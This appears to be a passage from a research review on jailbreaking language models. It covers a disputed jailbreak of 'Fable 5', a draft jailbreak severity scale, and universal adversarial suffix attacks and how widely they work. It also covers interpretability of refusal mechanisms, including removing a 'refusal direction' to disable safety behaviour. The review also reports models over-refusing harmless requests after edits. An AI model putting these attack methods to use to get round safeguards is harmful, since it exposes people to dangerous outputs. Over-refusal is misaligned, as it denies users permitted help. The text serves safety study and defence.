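The margin also weakens jailbreaks. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and truly harmful requests score at least 80. A disguise that lowers the score by 25 points would get a harmful request with a score of 80 past a filter that blocks everything above 60, but not past one that blocks everything above 30. The stricter filter would let through only milder disguised requests, those that would otherwise score between 30 and 55.

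Anthropic considers this last kind of jailbreak minor, ranking it below narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones, even if it also gets the model to answer some ambiguous requests.

People claimed to have broken Fable 5 almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers and that the rest contained only general public information. It also argued that getting a model past its own refusals does not disable the separate filters. By that standard, an attack can defeat the model's safety training without counting as a true jailbreak of the product.

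A report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much larger consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. The security executive Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted flaws, which the model refused to review for security issues but agreed to fix. In several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

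On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

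Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so most accounts of the government's reasoning rely on unnamed officials. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. An official said that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set. Another source said that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* also reports the argument that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too.

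Anthropic answered that the technique was narrow and the results were ordinary. In its later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also warned that recalling models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

Most outside experts who commented agreed. Moussouris argued that fixing flaws and testing the repairs is everyday defensive work, and that no one could remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But the security writer Schneier (2026) said without qualification in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that users had got around the restriction on cyberattacks within days. Senator Mark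 Warner accepts that export limits on such models may sometimes be justified, but criticised the lack of a transparent process.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how dangerous the output was, though much of it came through Anthropic. The company gave Moussouris the paper and ran the comparisons with other models itself. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the other signatories were relying on second-hand accounts.

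The government's concern about the filters was more reasonable than its critics acknowledged. Fable 5 refused one description of a task but accepted another that led to much the same work, which suggests that its safeguards depended partly on wording. Anthropic's "minor" label also fits the bug-finding better than the exploit, because the company itself lists exploit development among the high-risk uses its filters should block. Still, the filters had a deliberately wide safety margin, so a gap at the edge of it is weak evidence that someone could get ransomware out of the model.

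The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the company agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious use, to look for security risks and fix them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

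The 99% figure is for a known technique that the developer had specifically trained the filter to catch, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would catch the next rewording. The new filter also flags more harmless requests from ordinary users during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this kind of damage, and after the model's return she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that shut out defenders. Anthropic can loosen its filters, though, and it later adjusted Fable 5's biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests.

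### The draft severity scale

During the dispute, there was no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
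- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. A technique that needs many retries scores low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the score for capability gain if an attacker needs expert knowledge to pick out the results that work.

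In the draft, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth but can still score points on the other three axes. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero for capability gain, and the draft rates it CJS-0, harmless by definition, whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but today the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects it. The Amazon technique would probably get some credit for breadth, since it worked on several vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the technique would get little or no credit for capability gain. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 therefore depends more on what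 other models can do than on the technique being narrow.

The breadth axis puts techniques that work for many kinds of task on the same scale as techniques that work for a single task on thousands of targets, even though these are different kinds of breadth. It also covers only cybersecurity. Anthropic leaves ordinary fraud and scams outside these filters, so unlocking every kind of scam would not add to a jailbreak's breadth.

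Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They may raise it if the technique, however narrow, produces even one dangerous output, if nobody can fix the weakness soon, or if the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other known ones. These are matters of judgement, and two assessors could easily disagree about when an output is severe enough to raise the level.

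### Does narrowness limit harm?

Anthropic's stated strategy for Fable 5 was to ensure that jailbreaks were either narrow or required a lot of resources to produce. Accepting narrow jailbreaks is fairly well justified when a harmful plan has many steps, because each search for another jailbreak takes time and gives the developer's monitoring another chance to detect the attempt.

OpenAI's 2025 bounty offered one prize for a single universal prompt that got through all ten questions, and two fifths as much to a team that needed several prompts. The smaller prize implies that narrow jailbreaks are less valuable, but also that a set of them can get through the same questions.

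The argument is weaker when an attacker can get the other steps elsewhere. Timm and colleagues point out that people blocked by one model's safeguards can look for another model that will help. If a poorly protected model can supply nine of a plan's ten steps, the attacker only needs a jailbreak that gets the tenth from the strongest model.

It fails altogether when a single answer is enough to cause the harm, which is why the draft scale makes an exception for severe outputs. A single answer seems more likely to be enough in cybersecurity than in biology. A working exploit for a common program can be reused with little further help, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon still has a lot of difficult laboratory work to do after getting an answer.

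A jailbreak report shows that a technique works on the tasks its finders tried, not that it fails on tasks they didn't try, so "narrow" often means only that nobody has yet demonstrated anything broader. Amazon's researchers, as Moussouris describes their work, were testing what the models would do with flawed code. Those tests could not establish whether a similar change of wording would work outside software security.

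Rewards for universal jailbreaks do little to fill this gap. A researcher who finds a prompt that gets a model to answer one dangerous biology request outside OpenAI's list can't win the main prize, although OpenAI may pay a smaller sum for partial wins. Anthropic's newer reporting programme for Fable 5 invites reports of any potential cyber jailbreak, which should bring in more reports of narrow jailbreaks, but only for cybersecurity.

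## How well does an attack built on a few requests work on others?

Researchers can test how broadly an attack works by building it on one set of harmful requests and trying it, unchanged, on others. Most of these experiments use suffixes, which are strings that the attacker appends to a request. The best suffixes usually keep most of their success rate on new requests from the same list and lose more of it on requests from a different list. But the new requests often closely resemble the old ones, and many of the answers counted as successes are of little use.

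### What the search minimises

An automatic search for a suffix needs a score to optimize. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing, with a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They targeted the opening because a request has many possible harmful answers, and aiming for one answer would tie the suffix to that request. They expected that a model that had begun by agreeing would go on to answer the request.

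For a batch of m requests, write qᵢ for a request, tᵢ for the agreeing opening that fits it and s for the suffix. The search tries to minimise the average loss

L(s) = −(1/m) Σ log p(tᵢ | qᵢ + s),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the opening after reading the request and the suffix. Zou and colleagues add up the losses instead of averaging them, which makes no difference to which suffix is best.

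Users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities, so Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, scored the model's answers instead. A separate classifier gave each answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, and they searched for the suffix with the highest average score.

These two averages can favour different suffixes. Suppose a batch has nine ordinary requests and one unusual one, and treat the probability of an agreeing opening as if it were also the harmfulness score:

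| | Probability on the nine ordinary requests | Probability on the unusual request | Average loss (lower is better) | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Suffix B | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Suffix B has the lower average loss, because the logarithm heavily penalises a probability close to zero. Suffix A has the higher average score, because failing on the unusual request removes at most a tenth of the total. Minimising average loss therefore gives more weight to covering an unusual request than maximising average score does, but only if the request is in the batch.

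Both averages include only the requests in the batch. If nine are about fraud and one is about stalking, fraud counts nine times as much as stalking. Success on other requests is a by-product, and depends on what the model's internal processes for refusing different harms have in common.

### Results on held-out requests

Zou and colleagues built a suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others from the same list. Jawad and colleagues built theirs on 20 instructions and tested them on 50 others.

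| Study | Model | Success on the requests used to build the suffix | Success on held-out requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 98% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 88% | 84% |
| Jawad and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 95% | 90% |
| Jawad and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 92% |
| Jawad and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 68% |
| Jawad and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 55% | 44% |
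| Jawad and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 44% | 25% |

The drops in the 2023 study are too small to mean much, since each of the 25 requests accounts for four percentage points. More surprisingly, the shared suffix for Llama 2 worked on 84% of requests that were not used to build it, while the same search succeeded on only 56% when it built a separate suffix for each request.

The drops in the QROA study are larger, but they aren't necessarily caused by differences in the new requests. The search keeps whichever suffix does best on the 20 instructions used to build it, and part of that performance is luck. Some decline on new requests would therefore be likely even if they were no harder and no less familiar. The samples are also small. The 90% rate is 18 of 20 requests, and the 68% rate is 34 of 50.

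The measure of success is also generous, because an instruction counts as broken if the suffix works in at least 20% of repeated tries. A suffix that failed four times out of five on every instruction would score 100%. The paper's text describes a single query per instruction, which is hard to reconcile with this measure. When Jawad and colleagues turned off the randomness in the models' answers, success on GPT-4 Turbo was higher on the new instructions (60%) than on those used to build the suffix (50%), reversing the drop. In the Llama 2 figures, neither 44% of 20 instructions nor 25% of 50 is a whole number. These figures may be averages over several runs, or the sets may have had different sizes.

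Some work on "universal" suffixes has no held-out test. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) used a faster search method called exponentiated gradient descent. For each of four lists of harmful requests, it built one suffix on the first 50 requests and scored it on the same 50. Across the four lists, the suffixes still succeeded on only 12.5% of requests on Llama 2, 37.5% on Vicuna and 52% on Mistral, another open model. They are universal in that the search used many requests, but they failed on about half or more of those requests. The success rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges agreed.

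All the models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and many are small. Biswas and colleagues had little success transferring their suffixes to GPT-4o mini and several Claude models, so the table is not a reliable guide to how current commercial systems with separate filters would perform.

### How universality is distributed

An attacker can search for a suffix on just one request and then try it on others. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran the 2023 string search separately on each of 50 AdvBench requests. They then tried each of the 50 suffixes on all 50 requests, which gave 2,500 results per model. The table compares how often the suffixes worked on their own requests with how often the best single suffix worked across all 50.

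| Model | Each suffix on its own request | Best single suffix on all 50 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 34% | 88% |
| Llama 3 | 2% | 18% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 22% | 82% |
| Mistral v0.2 | 20% | 92% |
| Vicuna | 54% | 80% |

The search is evidently far from perfect, because if it always found the best possible suffix for its request, no borrowed suffix could do better. Huang and colleagues found that a suffix's success varied a good deal with the random state from which the search started, and that some starting requests produced better suffixes than others even after allowing for this. In one analysis on Llama 2, the five best suffixes had an average success rate of 61%, and the five worst never succeeded.

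The suffix that works on the most requests can come from a search that failed on the request it was built for, as happened on Llama 3. Among the Llama 3 suffixes from successful searches, none worked on more than 6% of the requests. A researcher who discarded the suffixes from failed searches would have overestimated Llama 3's resistance threefold.

Huang and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of single-request suffixes are universal, but they don't give the success rate a suffix needs to count as universal. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) give more detail for one small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. They built 1,200 suffixes, each on a single AdvBench request, and tried each one on 741 instructions from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, another test set, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded every answer from 0 to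 1, and a score of 0.65 or higher counted as a success.

Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, or about 15 of the 741. The strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The two papers are therefore compatible, because nearly every suffix works on some requests besides its own, but few work on many. Even 60% would fall short of the 75% that FAR.AI requires within a single domain before it calls a jailbreak universal.

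The distribution also differs greatly between models. In a smaller experiment on instructions not used in the search, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the average single-request suffix worked on 35% of instructions for Qwen 2.5, 11% for Gemma 2 and 2% for Llama 3.1. A researcher who tried only a handful of suffixes on Llama 3.1 would probably see only failures, which would be poor evidence that no broad suffix exists.

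These results raise some doubt about whether the multi-request objective is worth using. Ben-Tov and colleagues compared one joint search over ten requests with ten separate searches using the same total computing, three times for each model. At least one of the ten separate suffixes beat the joint one all three times on Qwen and twice on Llama 3.1, but never on Gemma. Picking the winner afterwards gives the separate searches an unfair advantage. But on Qwen and Llama 3.1, about a third of the single-request suffixes beat the joint one, so an attacker wouldn't need much luck to find one.

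### Hand-written templates

People also write universal attacks by hand, typically as a template with a slot for the request. The template might set up a role-play or give the model rules to follow. Its writer presumably tried it on some requests and improved it until it worked. Those requests are not a formal set, and there is seldom a record of them, so the term "held-out" is less meaningful for templates.

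Basani and Zhang also used their 100 out-of-distribution requests to test one fixed, hand-made attack, which shows the model examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The table compares this attack with the 2023 string search, which had the advantage of building a new suffix for each request. Both columns use the StrongREJECT grader.

| Model | Fixed hand-made attack | String search, run for each request |
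|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 84% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 59% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 17% |

The fixed attack did far better on four of the five models and failed completely on the fifth, Llama 2. This is evidence that a hand-made attack can work on many requests it wasn't tuned for, but that its success can depend heavily on the model. Llama 2 may have resisted the attack because its training taught it to refuse prompts of this form, in which case inserting a different harmful request would make no difference.

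Some methods combine the two approaches by starting from a hand-written text and altering it with a search. Huang and colleagues built pure string-search attacks and hybrid attacks on Llama 3, then tried the best of each against GPT-4o on 50 held-out AdvBench requests. The string search succeeded on 2% and the hybrid on 56%. Adding a term to the search that penalises the model's internal signs of refusal raised these figures to 22% and 76%. On a version of Llama 3 with extra defensive training, however, the improved string search succeeded on 74% and the improved hybrid on 46%.

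The GPT-4o comparison tests the attack on a new model as well as new requests. Meaningless strings may fail there mainly because GPT-4o processes them differently from Llama 3, so the 2% doesn't measure how well the string covers new harms.

### How different are the new requests?

Held-out requests, which the search did not use, are not necessarily unusual. Suppose, for simplicity, that AdvBench's requests form 58 groups of equal size, one for each distinct behaviour that Mazeika and colleagues counted. If a researcher draws 25 requests at random to build an attack, about a third of the remaining requests will repeat the intent of one of those 25. With groups of unequal size, the share would generally be higher. The 84% and 98% in the 2023 study are therefore partly results on new wordings of intents that the search had already used.

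Huang and colleagues tested a larger change in requests, from AdvBench to HarmBench. They chose the best suffix using 50 AdvBench requests, then tested it on 50 other AdvBench requests and on HarmBench's 200 ordinary requests. The table uses Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the judge throughout. The paper's main HarmBench results use a different judge, and using those results would make the drop on GPT-4o look like 20 percentage points instead of 32. The table's last two columns count a request as broken if any of the 50 suffixes in the collection worked on it.

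| Model | Best suffix, AdvBench | Best suffix, HarmBench | Any of 50 suffixes, AdvBench | Any of 50 suffixes, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 44% | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 58% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 52% | 32% | – | 54% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 36% | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 83% | 96% | 99% |

The single suffix lost between 7 and 32 points. The collection lost at most ten, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo it gained three. Some other suffix, also built on AdvBench, therefore worked on most of the HarmBench requests that the best suffix missed on GPT-4o. The change from AdvBench to HarmBench limits an attacker who can make 50 tries much less than one who relies on a single suffix.

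This is the closest any of these experiments on fixed suffixes comes to a test of distance, but HarmBench isn't very far from AdvBench. Its 200 ordinary requests were modelled partly on AdvBench, and Huang and colleagues themselves describe AdvBench as a similar proxy for the attacker's real targets.

HarmBench may also be harder. Biswas and colleagues scored each suffix on the same requests they had used to find it, so distance from those requests cannot explain differences between the lists. Across the five models they attacked, success was 28% on AdvBench, 21% on HarmBench, 39% on JailbreakBench and 38% on a list called MaliciousInstruct. Their models and judges differ from those of Huang and colleagues, so the seven-point gap between AdvBench and HarmBench should not be subtracted from the drop on GPT-4o.

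In other tests, changing the list of requests had smaller or inconsistent effects. Huang and colleagues took a suffix that worked on 88% of their AdvBench requests for Llama 2 and tried it on 50 requests from a separate toxicity dataset, where it worked on 80%. On Mistral v0.1, the same suffix worked on 84% of each list.

Basani and Zhang's attack, GASP, trains a language model on AdvBench to write a new suffix for every request, so only the method is universal. With one attempt per request, GASP succeeded against Mistral on 64% of the out-of-distribution requests, 56% of AdvBench and 55% of HarmBench. Against Llama 2, it succeeded on 9% of the out-of-distribution requests, 24% of AdvBench and 15% of HarmBench. GASP did worst on the out-of-distribution requests only against Llama 2, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone did not drive these results. With ten attempts per request, GASP succeeded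 against Llama 2 about as often on the out-of-distribution requests (64%) as on AdvBench (63%).

Whether an attack works on a request also depends on how the request is worded. In Zou and colleagues' study, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the requests then worked. Most of the failures were therefore at least partly due to phrasing, rather than entirely due to the type of harm requested.

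These tests show that a fixed suffix can generalise to other requests on the standard lists, but not whether success falls gradually or sharply as requests become less like those used to build the suffix. None of them plots success against that difference, and none uses a set of requests chosen for being rare or strange. A better test would build one suffix on each of two very different lists and try both suffixes on both lists. If the first list's suffix did worse on the second list than the second list's own suffix, the difficulty of the requests alone could not explain the gap.

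### Compliance and useful answers

The search rewards suffixes that make the model begin by agreeing, but such an opening is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harmful answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the model sometimes began by agreeing and then refused. They also found that many suffixes still helped the attack when the researchers wrote the agreeing opening for the model, so the best suffixes must do more than produce the word "Sure".

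Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, because some models are better than others at, for example, giving correct instructions. This is a sensible way to measure whether safety training has failed, but it doesn't measure how much help the user got.

The simplest automatic test looks for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. Basani and Zhang compared this test with two stricter judges on the same attacks:

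| Attack and model | No refusal phrase found | StrongREJECT | GASPEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hand-made attack on Llama 3 | 100% | 48% | 54% |
| Fixed hand-made attack on Mistral | 100% | 59% | 62% |
| GASP on Llama 2, ten attempts | 0% | 31% | 64% |

In the first two rows, about half of the apparent successes were not harmful answers by the stricter standards. In the third row, some harmful answers were counted as failures, presumably because they included a refusal phrase. Basani and Zhang designed GASPEval and used it to train GASP, so it may overstate their attack's success. StrongREJECT's 31% is probably more reliable.

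Better judges also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 regularly classified fake news articles and hateful political speeches as safe, which would make an attack seem to work on fewer kinds of requests than it does. They used two judges on HarmBench, and neither was consistently stricter. HarmBench's own judge gave a higher success rate than Llama Guard 2 on GPT-4o (56% against 44%) and a lower one on GPT-4 (26% against 32%).

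A study's setup can affect its reported success rate more than whether the requests were held out. Four of the studies ran the 2023 string search on AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B, with a separate suffix for each request. Zou and colleagues reported 56% success, Basani and Zhang 46%, Huang and colleagues 34%, and Biswas and colleagues 12%. The studies differed in their judges and samples, and probably in how long they ran the search. They may also have given the model different standing instructions. Huang and colleagues included a safety reminder and noted that removing such instructions raised another attack's success from 0% to 32%. Comparing one paper's success rate on the requests used to build an attack with another paper's rate on held-out requests is therefore almost useless for judging generalisation.

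An answer can also pass a good judge and still be useless. One AdvBench request asks for a machine that can extract information from people's minds. Huang and colleagues present an answer from OpenAI's o3-mini as a successful jailbreak, but it describes an impressive device that nobody could build. Another of their examples pairs a request about hacking a government database with a script of pandemic misinformation. The mismatch may be an editing mistake, but a judge that only classifies answers as safe or unsafe could well count such an answer as a success.

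Biswas and colleagues' judge instructions are stricter about relevance and exclude vague or very short answers. But they accept code with errors, and they accept unfinished answers because the judge gets only the first 200 tokens (word pieces). The judge doesn't check whether the instructions in an answer would work.

This limitation probably matters most for unusual technical requests. A model may have been trained on thousands of phishing emails but very little text about an obscure industrial process. A suffix that stops it from refusing cannot supply the missing knowledge, so the model might comply with very rare requests but give worse answers to them. Most of the suffix experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which makes this drop in quality more likely. A stronger model might refuse more often but give far more dangerous answers when it complies.

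## Why do attacks and refusals carry over between unrelated harms?

A suffix built on one harmful request often works on requests about different harms, which suggests that a model's refusals of those harms share some internal mechanisms. Researchers can test this in models with downloadable weights by altering those mechanisms and checking which behaviours change. They have found mechanisms shared across harms, both for refusing and for producing harmful answers. But nearly all the evidence comes from common kinds of harm and fairly small models. A shared refusal mechanism also protects against an unusual request only if the model detects that the request is harmful.

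### One direction for refusal

Each layer of a model represents every token of a text as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests from four lists, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones:

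r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

They calculated this difference at many layers and positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 3) and r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (6, 2) has 6 units along this direction, and removing them leaves (1.2, −1.6).

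Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, but with the refusal direction removed they refused far fewer and gave many unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers edited the weights to remove the direction permanently, three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78% to 84% of 159 HarmBench requests. Llama 2 7B did so for 23% with its standard instructions and 80% without them.

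This was strong evidence that one small change can disable refusal across many harms at once. But because the harmful requests came from mixed lists, the experiment didn't test whether a direction found with one kind of harm also controls refusals of another. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones, so the subtraction could not separate refusing from recognising harm.

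*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing prompts the models refused with prompts they didn't.

### How universal suffixes crowd out the request

Arditi and colleagues also added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests for the smallest Qwen model. The suffix reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to this direction normally draw on the harmful request, but they drew mostly on the adversarial suffix when it was present. One suffix on one model is weak evidence, but Ben-Tov and colleagues later found much the same pattern in a much larger collection of suffixes.

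They examined attention, the process by which a model updates its representation of one token with information from earlier tokens. A chat model's input ends with a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's message, and the model begins its answer from there. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of the attention output at the last of these tokens came from the suffix. If y is the total output and y(suffix) is the suffix's contribution, the suffix's dominance is

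D = (y(suffix) · y) / ‖y‖².

The values for all the earlier tokens add up to 1, so a high value for the suffix leaves little for the request. The adversarial suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, such as formatting instructions or a hand-written jailbreak.

Universality tended to rise with dominance. For 350 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, the rank correlation between the two reached 0.55 at layer 20, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The pattern remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at requests the model had refused, so dominance is not simply a by-product of successful attacks. Results on Qwen 2.5 1.5B were similar. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in the universality rankings unexplained.

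The researchers used several interventions to test whether this flow of information causes the attack to work. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma, blocking attention from the suffix to the formatting tokens almost always restored the refusal. They also took 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

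They also built a defence that finds the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. On a set of 1,500 attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B. Scores for general knowledge and helpfulness dropped by at most about two percentage points.

These tests show that the attacks depend on this route, but they don't show that dominance makes a suffix universal. A fourth experiment gives more direct evidence. When the search for a suffix also rewarded attention to the suffix, the suffixes worked on more requests, with the average share rising from 11% to 21% on Gemma and from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1. On Qwen it rose only from 35% to 39%, so dominance probably matters more in some models than in others.

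If the suffix supplies most of the information where the answer begins, the request's topic, such as malware or hate speech, matters less. The model can still write a relevant answer because the answer's tokens can draw on the request directly. Huang and colleagues similarly suggested that their broadest suffixes turn off a general refusal mechanism instead of forcing one particular answer.

A suffix may sometimes crowd out the request so much that the model no longer answers it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) built shared suffixes for two Qwen 2.5 models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The models complied, but wrote about unrelated subjects such as Marvel characters and fitness tips.

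### Weights shared across harm categories

In their main experiment, Orgad and colleagues studied what happens after refusal fails. They set selected weights to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 to test whether a model uses the same weights to write malware as to write hate speech.

They first used a jailbroken copy of each model to answer AdvBench requests. For every weight W, they then calculated

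I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(answer | request),

and averaged it over the requests. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly −I(W), so a strongly negative score marks a weight whose removal would make the harmful answer less likely. They made a similar calculation on ordinary instructions and spared the weights that mattered most for those. The weights they removed made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

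To test transfer between harms, the researchers selected weights using one category and measured harmful answers in another. A language model labelled each AdvBench request with every category that applied, and the researchers removed requests that belonged to both. For example, a request for malware that steals personal data could not help select weights for a test on privacy violations. The test requests came from a different list, HEx-PHI, and the researchers removed overlapping requests there too. This separates the harms much more cleanly than leaving out one of AdvBench's categories.

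They then attacked the altered models by disabling refusal and supplying the start of a harmful answer. In almost every pair of categories, removing weights chosen with one harm substantially reduced harmful answers about the other. Weights chosen with malware requests, for instance, also affected hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights chosen for different harms overlapped considerably, but barely overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

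Orgad and colleagues separately measured whether the altered models could still refuse harmful requests, recognise them and explain why they were harmful. The table gives results for two models after the researchers removed weights chosen using all of AdvBench. For every row except refusal, they wrote the first words of the model's answer so that a refusal could not hide the ability being tested.

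| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before | Qwen 2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

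Harmful answers nearly disappeared, and the models' other abilities mostly survived. But Llama now labelled almost a third of harmless requests as harmful, and it refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The shared weights may therefore support answers on any subject close to those the model has learned to refuse, not just harmful answers. Training the altered models on just 30 harmful examples partly restored their ability to give harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge was still there.

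Refusal depended on a much narrower range of layers than harmful answers did. Orgad and colleagues could disable it by removing refusal weights from five to seven consecutive layers, in models with 32 to 64 layers. Removing the weights for harmful answers from any consecutive range of up to a quarter of a model's layers did not have the full effect. An attack that interferes with refusal in so few layers would plausibly affect many harms at once, and the shared weights for harmful answers would then help the model comply with all of them.

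It is less clear that this applies to rare harms. The five test categories are all standard ones, and the researchers ran a comparison only if at least 50 requests remained for choosing the weights, so small categories could not be used to choose them. The shared structure may also come partly from safety training. With refusal disabled and similar limits on lost trivia accuracy, removing weights cut harmful answers by 39% in a version of OLMo 3 7B that had learned only from example answers, and by 94% in a later version that had also learned to prefer some answers to others. If training on refusals creates much of the shared structure, harms that the training never covered may not be part of it.

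### More than one refusal direction

Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some of these refusals concerned harms such as hate speech and crime, while others concerned incomplete questions or things the model couldn't do. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical.

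If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, removing one from the other leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length. At a cosine of 0.5, this is 87%, so removing the hate speech direction could leave most of the crime direction in place. The table shows how often removing a direction made models stop refusing harmful requests they had previously refused, all from a shared test set.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
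|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
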